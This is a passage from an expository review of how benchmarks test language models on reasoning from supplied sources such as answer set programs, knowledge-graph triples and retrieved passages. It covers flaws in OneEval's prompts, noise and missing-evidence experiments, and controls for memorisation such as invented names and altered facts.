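For S = {bird, canFly}, the simplified rules are "a bird can fly" and "an injured animal is abnormal". Starting from the fact that Tweety is a bird, they give exactly S, so S is an answer set. For S = {bird, abnormal}, step 2 deletes the rule about flying, and the remaining rule applies only to injured animals. The smaller set {bird} already satisfies that rule and the starting fact, so S is not an answer set. The prompt that Chen and colleagues print for OneEval includes the requirement that no smaller set suffice, so the models received the correct definition.

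Some programs have several answer sets. Take these two rules:

```
quillmere :- not ostrel.
ostrel :- not quillmere.
```

One answer set contains only `quillmere` and the other only `ostrel`. `quillmere` therefore counts as true if a conclusion has to hold in at least one answer set, but not if it has to hold in every one, so a test must also specify which requirement applies.

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on problems with defaults and exceptions. The models averaged 59.0% when a conclusion had to hold in every answer set and 52.9% when one was enough. When the models instead wrote a logic program and a solver computed its answer sets, the averages rose to 90.5% and 81.0%. The models could also correct their programs after seeing the solver's output. As with the Python programs discussed earlier, much of the improvement comes from leaving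 the computation to other software.

The solver did not help on BoardgameQA, whose problems explicitly state which rule takes priority. The average was 84.7% without the solver and 82.4% with it. Ishay and Lee suggest that explicit priorities give models a simple procedure to follow, but add that the models may have seen this 2023 benchmark in training.

### Producing a whole answer set

In SymTex-ASC, OneEval's logic dataset, the model is given a program and must write one complete answer set. The printed item has 19 facts and 22 rules, with names such as `P17` in place of words like "bird". The 31 entries in the expected answer are the 19 original facts, which the model only has to copy, and 12 conclusions.

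The listed answer is correct. Twelve of the rules produce one conclusion each, and the other 10 never apply. The longest chains have three steps. In one of them, the second step produces `-P9("John", "Barbara", "Lucas")`, which the third step's rule has to match with `-P9(V2, V3, V4)`. Here `V3` must stand for Barbara, although it stands for Charles in most of the program's other rules. A model that carries the old value over will miss the third step's conclusion and, with exact match, score zero for the whole item.

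This scoring is severe for long answers. A model that got each of the 31 entries right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the full set only about 39% of the time.

A clear strength of the item is that no model can have learned facts about `P17` in training, so the answer has to come from the prompt. But the item does not test reasoning with exceptions, which is the distinctive feature of answer set programming. No `not` condition blocks a rule that would otherwise apply, so a model could ignore every `not` in the program and still get the right answer. Other items may demand more of this reasoning.

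Ren and colleagues show how much the required output matters. Their benchmark, ASPBench, includes the same task as SymTex-ASC and two easier ones, each with 1,000 generated programs. These are the scores when the programs were in formal notation:

| Task | Measure | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one statement true, false or unknown | F1 | 0.672 | 0.982 |
| Judge whether a given set is an answer set | F1 | 0.645 | 0.873 |
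| Write out an answer set | Exact match | 0.240 | 0.817 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because guessing would score about 0.5 on the second task and almost nothing on the third, and each program in the first task has only one answer set. Still, a model that labels single statements almost perfectly may often fail to write out a full answer set. Part of the difficulty is noticing omissions. When Ren and colleagues deleted one fact from a correct answer set, the models wrongly accepted the result 39% of the time.

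Generated programs also seem easier than real ones. On 47 classic programs for problems such as Sudoku and map colouring, the models averaged 8.6% at writing out an answer set, and the best scored 26.4%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote out a correct answer set for 81.7% of the generated programs, compared with 25.6% for DeepSeek-V3. But V3 scored higher on OneEval, with 48.9% to R1's 32.2%. The items and prompts differ, and Ren and colleagues used another model to convert free-form answers into a standard format before scoring. OneEval's result may therefore depend partly on how well each model followed the output format.

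### OneEval's definition and its data

All of OneEval's logic items are answer set programs, even though Chen and colleagues' definition of a logic source describes an ontology and would fit SNOMED CT well.

Ontologies and answer set programs overlap. The definition mentions "axioms or rules", and a program can express part of a class hierarchy, as in `book(X) :- novel(X)`. But a model that reads ontologies well could still do badly on SymTex-ASC, where it would have to treat missing facts differently, accept that new facts can cancel old conclusions, and list every conclusion instead of answering one question. A model could also do well on SymTex-ASC but read ontologies badly, since the printed program has no restriction like the one that guarantees *The Salt Ledger* a publisher. OneEval's average of 25% on logic therefore measures how well models compute answer sets and isn't evidence of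 how well they read ontologies.

A lack of suitable datasets may have contributed to the mismatch. Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi catalogued 83 datasets for systems that combine neural networks with formal reasoning in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*. They found no commonly accepted set of benchmarks, tasks and measures. Many systems use either graphs designed for predicting missing links or ontology benchmarks designed for deduction, but rarely both.

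Yang and colleagues' method could help fill the gap. A designer could write a prompt containing the axioms needed for a conclusion and some distractors, and replace the real names with invented ones. The model would judge whether a statement follows from the axioms, contradicts them or does neither, and a reasoner could check every label.

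## Making sure the prompt contains what the question needs

A supplied-source test only works if the answer follows from the material in the prompt. If a needed fact is missing, a wrong answer is weak evidence about how well the model reads. How often facts are missing depends on how the designer fills the prompt.

### Three ways to fill the prompt

Take the question of where the publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* has its offices. A designer has three options:

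| Material in the prompt | For this question | What a wrong answer can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evidence | The two triples of the answer path | The model failed to join the facts |
| Exact evidence with distractors | The same two triples among, say, 200 others | The model failed to find the facts or to join them |
| Retrieved material | Whatever a search program ranks highest | Either of these, or the search missed a fact |

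With any of the three, the answer key may also be wrong, or the scorer may reject a good answer.

Giving the model only the exact evidence makes its errors easiest to diagnose, but people who use a model have rarely picked out the two relevant facts beforehand. Retrieved material is the most realistic, but errors on it are the hardest to interpret. The middle option, adding distractors to the exact evidence, ensures that the prompt contains what the question needs and lets the designer control everything else in it. Asking the same questions with and without the distractors also measures how much the distractors lower performance.

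Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, compared several ways of filling the prompt. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the same questions and instructions and changed only the facts. WebQSP contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) adds further conditions to such questions. Both draw on Freebase. The scores are the percentages of questions for which a model gave the complete set of correct answers, averaged over the seven models:

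| Facts in the prompt | WebQSP | Tokens | CWQ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 facts most similar to the question | 28.5 | 311 | 10.4 | 318 |
| Up to 100 facts from SubgraphRAG, a trained retriever | 43.9 | 2,139 | 27.0 | 2,067 |
| Jwa and colleagues' own selection, 15 to 19 facts on average | 54.1 | 414 | 27.3 | 505 |
| The annotated answer path | 64.6 | 425 | 35.2 | 468 |

The same models score from 28.5 to 64.6 on WebQSP, depending on how the facts were chosen. Even the last row understates how well they answer from the facts they are given, because the annotated path was empty for 125 of the 1,628 WebQSP questions and 787 of the 3,531 CWQ questions. If the models got all of those wrong, they correctly answered about 70% of the remaining questions in WebQSP and 45% in CWQ.

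On WebQSP, SubgraphRAG's facts included all the reference answers more often than Jwa and colleagues' selection did, but the models still did worse with them. The extra facts apparently hurt these fairly small models more than the better coverage helped. On CWQ, stronger models did 3.5 to 7.6 points better with SubgraphRAG's facts.

A wrong answer can come from missing evidence or poor reading, and telling which requires checking the prompt itself. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition does not refer to the answer key, so a context can be sufficient even if the key is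 wrong.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. It classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of 500 questions from Musique, a dataset of multi-step questions with 20 passages each. Across their datasets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so a correct answer does not prove that the prompt contained enough information.

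### How OneEval fills its prompts

OneEval uses retrieved material. A program turns the query and each fragment of the source into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the query's vector q with each fragment's vector s:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The program ranks the fragments by this value and puts the highest-ranked ones into the prompt.

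This method favors facts that resemble the question, but the answer may also depend on facts that don't. The question "In which city does the publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* have its offices?" resembles `(The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Quillmere Press)`, because both name the book. It is less similar to `(Quillmere Press, city, Varnholt)`, because it never mentions Quillmere Press. In a graph with thousands of firms, thousands of triples would match the word "city" equally well. The program would have to read the first triple to know which firm to look for, and a single ranking by similarity cannot do that.

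Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieved context may contain noise, and present this as a realistic test of resilience. But their quality checks would not detect missing evidence. For the three science datasets, GPT-4o checked the answers against the original text or graph, not against the fragments that the models would later receive, so a question could pass even if those fragments lacked the evidence needed to answer it.

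### What the printed prompts contain

Two of the prompts that Chen and colleagues print seem to have this problem. The PeopleRelQA question is which screen partner of the lead actor in the Chinese production *Lijian Zongheng* has also worked with the actor Chen Daoming, and the listed answer is Wang Zhiwen. None of the 50 triples in the prompt mentions the production or either man. Fourteen are about a Japanese story in which the manager of a school baseball team reads a book by Peter Drucker. Altogether, 42 name a lead actor or main character of some other title, so the search apparently matched the phrase "lead actor" but not the title.

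If a prompt lacks the evidence a question needs, a model can only answer correctly from memory or by guessing. The 16 models with published results scored between 0% and 6.8% on PeopleRelQA. Evidence missing from many prompts would explain such scores, but so would very hard questions. Chen and colleagues built each question from a known path in the graph, so they could have put that path in every prompt and used retrieval only for the distractors.

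The PharmKGQA prompt contains eight quotations from papers and one triple, which links the gene p105Rb to the eye cancer retinoblastoma. The question is what is connected to 1,25-dihydroxycholecalciferol, a form of vitamin D, "through O". The listed answer is intercellular adhesion molecule 1, but neither it nor the vitamin appears in the prompt, and nothing explains what "O" stands for. This example is probably not typical, because models scored between 17.7% and 45.7% on PharmKGQA, which would be difficult if many of the prompts lacked evidence.

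The MatTextQA item about phases of ice, mentioned earlier, has the opposite problem. The prompt contains the evidence, but the printed output of 85% contradicts it. The confusion might have come from a passage on a different material, which gives 86.6% as a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data. If the scoring key also has 85%, a language model that reads the passages correctly is marked wrong.

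A model could answer the BioTextQA item without reading the passages, because the correct option repeats most of the question's wording. The question is what the genomic activity of the malaria parasite in human blood cells is, and the correct option is "Genomic Activity of the Parasite in Human Blood Cells".

Other prompts do contain what the question needs. The AffairQA question asks when a forest park in the city of Yongkang was built, and one of the 20 triples in the prompt gives the date. Another triple gives the date for a different park, which makes it a good distractor.

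These examples show that such faults occur, but they are not enough to estimate an error rate. Chen and colleagues print one item per dataset and do not describe how they chose it. Even if they chose it at random, one failure in one draw is compatible with any failure rate from about 3% to 100%. They may also have shortened or mixed up some prompts when preparing the appendix.

### An audit that would give a rate

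An audit of OneEval could work like this:

1. Draw 100 items at random from each of the 11 datasets.
2. Give two people the exact prompts that the models received, without the answer key. For each item, they record whether the prompt is sufficient, what the answer is and which lines they used.
3. Compare their answers with the key and have them discuss any disagreements.
4. Report missing evidence, wrong keys and unclear questions separately for each dataset.

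A sample of this size would put each rate within about nine points of the true value. SKA-Bench's experts typically needed five minutes per item. At that pace, the two readers would spend about 180 hours in total, which is modest for a benchmark meant to rank the leading models.

The sample has to be random. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects *MMLongBench-Doc*, a set of questions about long documents. It looked for errors among the questions that one system had answered confidently but wrongly. The paper notes that this finds mistakes efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unknown.

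Software can do part of this checking. For PeopleRelQA, a program could check all 200 prompts for the triples on the known path. Searching for the answer's name is easier but less reliable. In Joren and colleagues' test, this method was right about 81% of the time. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a search found the reference answer in the passages for all 1,000 questions, but 4% of the 200 contexts checked in an audit were judged insufficient. Canedo found that, among 11 three-hop questions whose triples included the answer's name, three had no path from the question to that answer.

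*WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of office agents that use tables, documents and graphs, combined both kinds of check. It re-ran every table query behind the reference answers and verified every quoted passage and graph path. Three people then reviewed the same 200 items and found, by majority vote, that all 200 were answerable, had the right answer and needed every intended source. With no failures in 200, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%.

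### Errors in existing graph datasets

Many tests reuse older question sets and inherit their mistakes. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) audited 16 sets of questions about knowledge graphs. They drew 300 random questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from most of the others, more than 1,000 in all. Two people with experience in the field reviewed each item and resolved disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged only 57% of the answers correct.

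| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0 |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3 |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0 |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0 |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.7 |

Some reference answers are wrong. WebQSP gives 2005 as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and gives 1984, the year Michael Jordan debuted in the NBA, as the year he returned. Other answer keys list only some of the valid answers. Some questions, such as what to do in Atlanta with children, have no definite answer.

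The figures are rough. With 60 questions, the margin of error is up to about 13 points either way, and the paper gives MetaQA's rate as 20% in one place and 25% in another.

Zhang and colleagues judged the answers against the world as it is now, which is too strict for a test that supplies the source in the prompt. They count WebQSP's answer that Ollanta Humala is president of Peru as an error because he left office in 2016. But if the triples in the prompt give Humala as president, then Humala is the grounded answer. They also criticise an answer in MetaQA, a set of film questions, for leaving out a film released in 2023, long after the dataset was made. When Jwa and colleagues followed MetaQA's annotated relations through its own graph, they obtained the listed answers for all but a few questions. A dataset can therefore agree almost entirely with its source even if only 20% of its answers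 are accurate when judged against the world.

*How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) identifies questions in the PathQuestion dataset that are badly worded because their templates add a restriction, such as a person's gender, that the graph does not support. A language model helped to find these questions, and the paper does not treat the flagged share as an error rate.

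Liu and colleagues had experts clean their material before using it in SKA-Bench. They started with 900 graph questions from WebQSP and CWQ and ended with 233, but they do not report how many they removed because of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues instead generated a new dataset from Wikidata. They accepted a question only if a formal query returned the listed answers, and 96% of the 300 questions they checked manually were correct.

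### Adding noise on purpose

Experts marked the evidence for every SKA-Bench item, so Liu and colleagues could vary the rest of the prompt. They ran four tests on eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

The first test added noise. The prompts always contained the evidence, and their total length grew to about 24,000 tokens. For the graph questions, that meant going from 34 triples to 1,167 on average. These are the F1 scores with the shortest and longest prompts:

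| Source | Shortest prompt (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 1,000 | 90.0 → 64.7 | 85.3 → 58.6 | 67.5 → 42.3 |
| Table | 1,000 | 62.0 → 58.2 | 51.4 → 38.2 | 27.6 → 13.1 |
| Graph and text | 4,000 | 83.1 → 71.9 | 77.4 → 67.4 | 67.0 → 49.3 |
| Table and text | 4,000 | 62.2 → 57.0 | 56.5 → 52.0 | 30.3 → 12.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 25 points on graphs but only four on tables. Liu and colleagues note that the distracting triples come from the same part of the graph as the evidence and often share its names and relations, while table rows are more independent of each other. Incomplete answer keys for the graph questions may also have contributed. They checked that the extra table rows did not affect the answers, but treated every unmarked triple as noise. Some of those triples may support correct answers that are missing from the key, and a model that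 gave those answers would lose credit.

The second test moved the evidence. The graph prompts had about 150 triples, roughly four of which mattered:

| Position of the evidence | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together at the start | 89.9 | 81.8 | 78.6 |
| Scattered at random | 81.6 | 73.4 | 60.0 |
| Together at the end | 89.4 | 83.7 | 75.7 |

These models scored 8 to 19 points lower when the evidence was scattered than when it was at the start. The test does not separate the effect of position from the effect of keeping the evidence together, though the similar scores for the start and the end suggest that keeping it together matters more. Canedo found that order had almost no effect. His models were mostly newer, and the answer path made up nearly half of a typical 50-triple prompt, so its triples stayed close together even in random order. That closeness does not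 explain why he also found no effect with 200 triples.

In the third test, on combining evidence, Liu and colleagues grouped the questions by whether they needed two, three, four or more pieces of evidence. Scores tended to fall as that number rose, especially when the source included a graph.

The fourth test removed all the marked evidence and left only noise, so the right response was to decline. Averaged over the four kinds of source, DeepSeek-R1 declined 78.7% of the time, GPT-4o 79.8% and Llama 3.1 8B 50.4%. TableGPT-2, a small model with extra training on tables, did best at 83.4%, although it was far behind DeepSeek-R1 at answering questions. A model that answers well when given the evidence may still fail to decline when the evidence is missing.

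### Noise compared with missing evidence

Canedo tested the two problems separately. In the first experiment, every prompt had 50 triples and always included the answer path. The other triples began as facts about things near those in the question. Canedo then replaced a growing share of them with triples from an unrelated question:

| Other triples replaced | Share of the prompt related to the question | F1 |
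|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.579 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.584 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.583 |
| All | 51% | 0.583 |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by only 0.003 across four models and 125 questions (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). The result was similar for the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, so memory does not explain it. The share of citations that matched a supplied triple fell from 0.914 to 0.888, so the models became slightly more likely to cite triples that were not in the prompt or to misquote them.

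This experiment compares two kinds of distractor, and the unrelated kind may well be easier to ignore. It does not show what happens without distractors. Canedo also tested that, using the path alone, 25 triples and 50 triples. On the 77 questions common to all three conditions, the scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730, and the differences were within the range of chance. The scores on each condition's full set of questions were 0.591, 0.737 and 0.649, but these are not directly comparable because the program had skipped questions whose graphs were too small for a given size, so the sets contained different questions.

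In the second experiment, Canedo replaced all of each question's triples with those from another question, which removed the answer path. When the models were told to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When they could also use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Most of the remaining score came from memory, since the models scored 0.006 on questions they could not answer without a graph.

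The experiments estimate an upper limit on the harm that moderate noise is likely to do to strong models, but they provide much less information about missing evidence, because the first always kept the whole path and the second removed all of it. A real search often finds only part of a path, and Canedo did not test that case or use a real retriever. If one of two needed triples is missing, the model may do no better than if both were missing.

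Some of Canedo's prompts were incomplete, even though he built them from the correct formal queries. Of the 117 questions that could be checked, only 92 had all their answers in the prompt. This included all 46 one-hop questions but only 4 of the 11 four-hop questions. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the prompt had triples about Alexander von Humboldt and the politician Alex Salmond, because the program had misidentified Pope.

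Noise can also do more harm than Canedo's results suggest. Jwa and colleagues tested their seven open models on CLUTRR, which asks how two people in an invented family are related. Adding two distractors that connected to people on the answer path reduced accuracy by 19% to 56%, depending on the model. Unlike facts about an unrelated topic, these distractors look like possible next steps. The models were also weaker than Canedo's, and some of the loss may come from unnecessary refusals, since the prompt allowed them to reply that the facts were insufficient.

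Jwa and colleagues also tested partly missing evidence by deleting one of the two facts needed to answer each of 330 questions. The three largest models generally replied that the facts were insufficient, but Llama 3.1 8B still answered 68% of the time and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B 64% of the time.

OneEval's PeopleRelQA item would not reveal this difference. A model that correctly replied that the triples do not mention *Lijian Zongheng* would score zero, as would one that invented a name, while a model that remembered Wang Zhiwen would get full credit.

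## Separating reading from remembering

Even when the prompt contains everything needed to answer a question, the model may answer from memory or by guessing. The multi-step questions in Musique, mentioned earlier, were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B has an F1 score above 26% on them without any text.

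Test designers have four main ways to control for memory. They can ask the questions without the source, replace real names with invented ones, use material newer than the model's training data, or alter the facts.

### Asking without the source

The simplest control is to ask the same questions again without the source. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with a list of triples and 30 right without it. The triples account for a net gain of 50. It is unclear whether the model remembered the other 30 answers or read them, because it may read an answer in the prompt even when it already knows it.

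A net gain can also hide losses on some types of question. Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 with and without retrieved passages on HybridRAG-Bench, their set of questions generated from scientific papers. These are its scores on the 863 questions about artificial intelligence:

| Type | Question only (%) | With retrieved passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Single-hop with conditions | 38.9 | 68.1 |
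| Multi-hop | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| Difficult multi-hop | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78.3 | 16.4 |
| Open-ended | 60.4 | 70.9 |

Across all 863 questions, the passages raised the score by only six points, from 37.8% to 43.7%. Without the counterfactual questions, which ask what would change if a fact were different, the gain would be about 16 points. The passages may have made the model too cautious on those questions. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they supplied neighbouring facts from the graph, which often led models to reply "I don't know".

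Designers can also analyze only the questions that a model fails to answer unaided. Canedo did this in several of his analyses, but he warns that a score of zero without the graph does not prove that the fact was missing from the model's training data. A model can also score zero on a hard question about a famous person, because it may know both of the facts it needs but fail to connect them until the prompt gives them together.

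### Invented names

If a source describes people and places that do not exist, the model cannot remember anything about them. Gu and colleagues used facts from Wikidata to build two versions of the same collection of 6,290 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, so the university's name still indicates which city it is in. General knowledge, such as knowing that hospitals have doctors, remains useful in both versions.

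The two versions have the same sentences and links, so a difference in scores should come from knowledge of the real names. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage:

KA = P_R − P_S

Here P_R is the score with real names and P_S is the score with invented ones. Suppose a model scores 30 with real names and 0 with invented names when it has no documents, and 75 and 65 when it has them. Its knowledge advantage falls from 30 points to 10, so the documents have replaced most, but not all, of what memory contributed.

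Testing both versions also makes failures easier to interpret. If a model does badly with invented names, the reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge that it usually relies on. If it scores much better with real names, the second explanation is more likely.

Gu and colleagues found that access to the documents raised scores in both versions and sometimes narrowed the gap, but did not close it. In the question-answering task, a search supplied the documents, so some of the remaining gap may come from cases where the search missed a document and the model filled in the missing fact from memory. A test that puts the exact evidence in every prompt would avoid this.

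Markowitz and colleagues ran a similar test on KG-LLM-Bench, their set of questions about graphs of historical countries. They took 100 invented country names from a name generator and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write another 600. Average accuracy over all models, formats and tasks was 0.385 with real names and 0.383 with invented ones. They conclude that models do not rely heavily on memory when reading a graph in the prompt.

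Their explanation is that memory could hardly help with these questions. Each prompt contains only a sample of the full graph. A model may know how many countries France borders, but that number is no use if the prompt lists only some of the borders. The results by task mostly fit this:

| Task | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Counting by relation | 0.423 | 0.420 |
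| Counting by neighbours | 0.443 | 0.432 |
| Most connected | 0.124 | 0.155 |
| Shortest path | 0.075 | 0.055 |

Triple retrieval, which asks whether a given triple is in the graph, is an exception. The true triples are real facts, and random swaps produced the false ones, so a model could often answer from memory. Accuracy still fell by only one point when invented names replaced the real ones. This is better evidence than the counting results that the models read the graph, although looking up a single triple is also the easiest of the five tasks.

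Scores for finding the most connected country went up with invented names. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that familiar names may lead a model to guess from memory. The overall average changed very little, partly because some models gained and others lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.472 to 0.502, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.383 to 0.357. The tiny overall difference does not show that invented names are unnecessary for ordinary questions, such as who founded a company, which a model can answer from memory.

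### Material newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized something that happened after its training data ended. Lin and colleagues show how quickly this protection disappears. They gave three Qwen models questions about films and sport that other researchers had written in March 2024, with no source:

| Model | Training data ends | Films (%) | Sport (%) | Sport, fast-changing facts only (%) |
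|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 27.4 |

When asked for the latest film Denis Villeneuve had worked on, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021). Qwen3-32B, which is less than half the size of either, correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). General improvements in the models probably explain some of the rise, but the increase on fast-changing facts is hard to explain without newer training data.

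For HybridRAG-Bench, Lin and colleagues therefore chose papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv after the models' published cutoff dates. They assume that all the facts in these papers are newer than the training data, so the models cannot answer from memory alone. This assumption is doubtful, because the seven models still answered between 20% and 44% of the questions correctly with no source, depending on the model and the field. Counterfactual and open-ended questions account for part of this, since a sensible general reply may be enough. But DeepSeek V3.2 also correctly answered 30.7% of the single-hop questions on artificial intelligence, which require one particular fact.

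A likely reason is that new papers repeat many old facts. A paper from last month may include the name of a well-known algorithm's developer, and a program that writes questions from the paper may turn that into a question. A designer who uses recency as a control has to check the date of each fact as well as the date of the document. Facts that never become public, such as those in a company's private graph, are safer.

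Because developers may train newer models on the same papers, Lin and colleagues designed their program to generate new questions from later ones.

### Altered facts

The controls so far try to make memory useless. Altering a fact instead makes the source and memory give different answers, so each answer indicates which one the model used. Suppose that the prompt contains this triple:

```
(Pride and Prejudice, author, Charlotte Brontë)
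```

A model that names Charlotte Brontë as the author has almost certainly read the altered triple. A model that answers "Jane Austen" has used its memory, but it may also have read the triple and rejected it. Altered facts therefore test whether a model accepts the source as well as whether it can read it.

Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between parts of the prompt and conflicts within the model's own knowledge, which appear when the model gives different answers to reworded versions of the same question.

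Estimates of how often models follow altered facts vary widely. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the altered fact, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, although the two teams also tested different models.

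Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied how the effect depends on the instructions. They first asked each of six models about each fact in several ways and treated only consistent answers as the model's beliefs. For each belief, they prepared a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that boulders from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

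They then gave the models these passages with different tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with its beliefs, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted them and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its beliefs. In both tasks, the source it was supposed to ignore still influenced its answers. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

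Conflict between the text and the models' prior knowledge had little effect when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. They could evidently find the altered statement, and much of the difficulty was in using it as the answer. Altered facts should at least be plausible, or a low score may mostly reflect the model's tendency to reject implausible statements. Invented names avoid the problem because the model has no prior knowledge of them.

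### A baseline that made graphs look harmful

A run without the source can be misleading if its instructions differ from those in the main run. Canedo discovered this problem in his own results and retracted a finding because of it.

His main prompt told models to answer using only the provided facts. For the first run without a graph, he removed both the facts and this instruction, and told the models to answer as well as they could. Each choice seems reasonable, since there is little point in restricting a model to facts it doesn't have. But the two runs then differed in whether models could answer from memory as well as in whether they had a graph.

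The comparison suggested that graphs helped with questions of one or two hops and did harm at three and four. Canedo at first took this as evidence that triples written as text interfere with longer chains of reasoning. He then ran the questions again with the original instruction and the words "No facts are available" in place of the graph. These are the F1 scores:

| Hops | Graph, supplied facts only | No graph, memory allowed | Apparent effect of graph | No graph, supplied facts only | Effect with matched prompts |
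|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 | +0.65 | 0.01 | +0.81 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.31 | +0.26 | 0.05 | +0.52 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.04 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.34 | 0.06 | +0.15 |

With matched prompts, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop and by 0.268 at three hops. The gain of 0.147 at four hops is inconclusive because it comes from only 12 questions. Seven of them showed no benefit, and the average gain would be 0.028 without the two largest.

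The reversal happened because the models followed the instruction to use only the supplied facts even when none were supplied. Over all the questions without a graph, F1 was 0.299 when the models could use memory and 0.035 under this instruction. A reworded version of the instruction gave 0.019. Declining to answer was the right response without any supplied facts, so these low scores do not show a fault in the models.

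The false effect appeared only on longer questions because those came from a different benchmark, whose answers the models remembered better. Without a graph, the models' F1 was 0.427 on that benchmark and 0.231 on the one with shorter questions. The graphs in the prompts for the longer questions were also more likely to lack part of the answer.

The matched comparison measures only what a graph adds for a model that is not allowed to use its memory. Its baseline is close to zero almost by design, so the gain is nearly the same as the score with the graph. Someone building a product may instead want to know what a graph adds for a model that can also use its memory.

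Canedo only partly answers that. When both runs allowed memory, the graph raised F1 by 0.699 at one hop and 0.234 at two, made no clear difference at three, and lowered it by 0.120 at four. But the instructions still differed. Models given the graph were told to combine it with their own knowledge, while models without it were told only to answer to the best of their knowledge. The four-hop result again comes from 12 questions, and most of their prompts lacked the full answer. It is still unclear whether a graph can hurt a model that is free to use its memory.

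The experiment also cannot show how the instruction affects performance when the graph is correct, because Canedo's scoring program handled the two prompts' answers differently. The stricter prompt required the answer on a labelled line, while the looser one allowed free prose. Depending on one setting in the program, the stricter prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039.

A test therefore needs two runs without the source. One should let the model answer from memory, to show which questions it can already answer. The other should keep the main prompt and remove only the facts, so that it can be compared fairly with the run that includes the source.

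### When the source may be false

KCQAD, one of OneEval's five text datasets, directly tests how models handle conflicts between documents and memory. Some of its 500 questions involve no conflict, and the rest involve one of two kinds. In the first, a fact has changed over time, such as who holds a political office. Chen and colleagues found such facts in Wikipedia tables and Wikidata and paired them with passages from Wikipedia as it stood at different times. For the second, they replaced a name or fact in a Wikipedia passage with a similar but false one.

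These two kinds can require opposite behaviour. If a document reports that someone took office after the model's training data ended, the model has to answer from the document rather than from memory. In the *Pokémon Legends: Z-A* question described earlier, it has to disregard the document's false claim about the developer and answer "Game Freak", although the prompt contains no warning that the document may be false.

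Memory may not be enough for this question either. The document dates the game's announcement to February 2024, so a model with older training data could only guess "Game Freak" from earlier games in the series. Removing the document would probably make the expected answer easier to give, which strongly suggests that the question does not test reading.

If the other prompts are like this one, a KCQAD score is hard to interpret. A model that always answered from the document would do well on changed facts and badly on falsified ones. A model that always answered from memory might do the opposite and still get the same score. Chen and colleagues do not give separate results for the two kinds of conflict. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the best overall score of any open model on OneEval, has the lowest published score on KCQAD, at 36.2%. It may have read the documents badly, or it may have followed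 the false ones more consistently than other models did.

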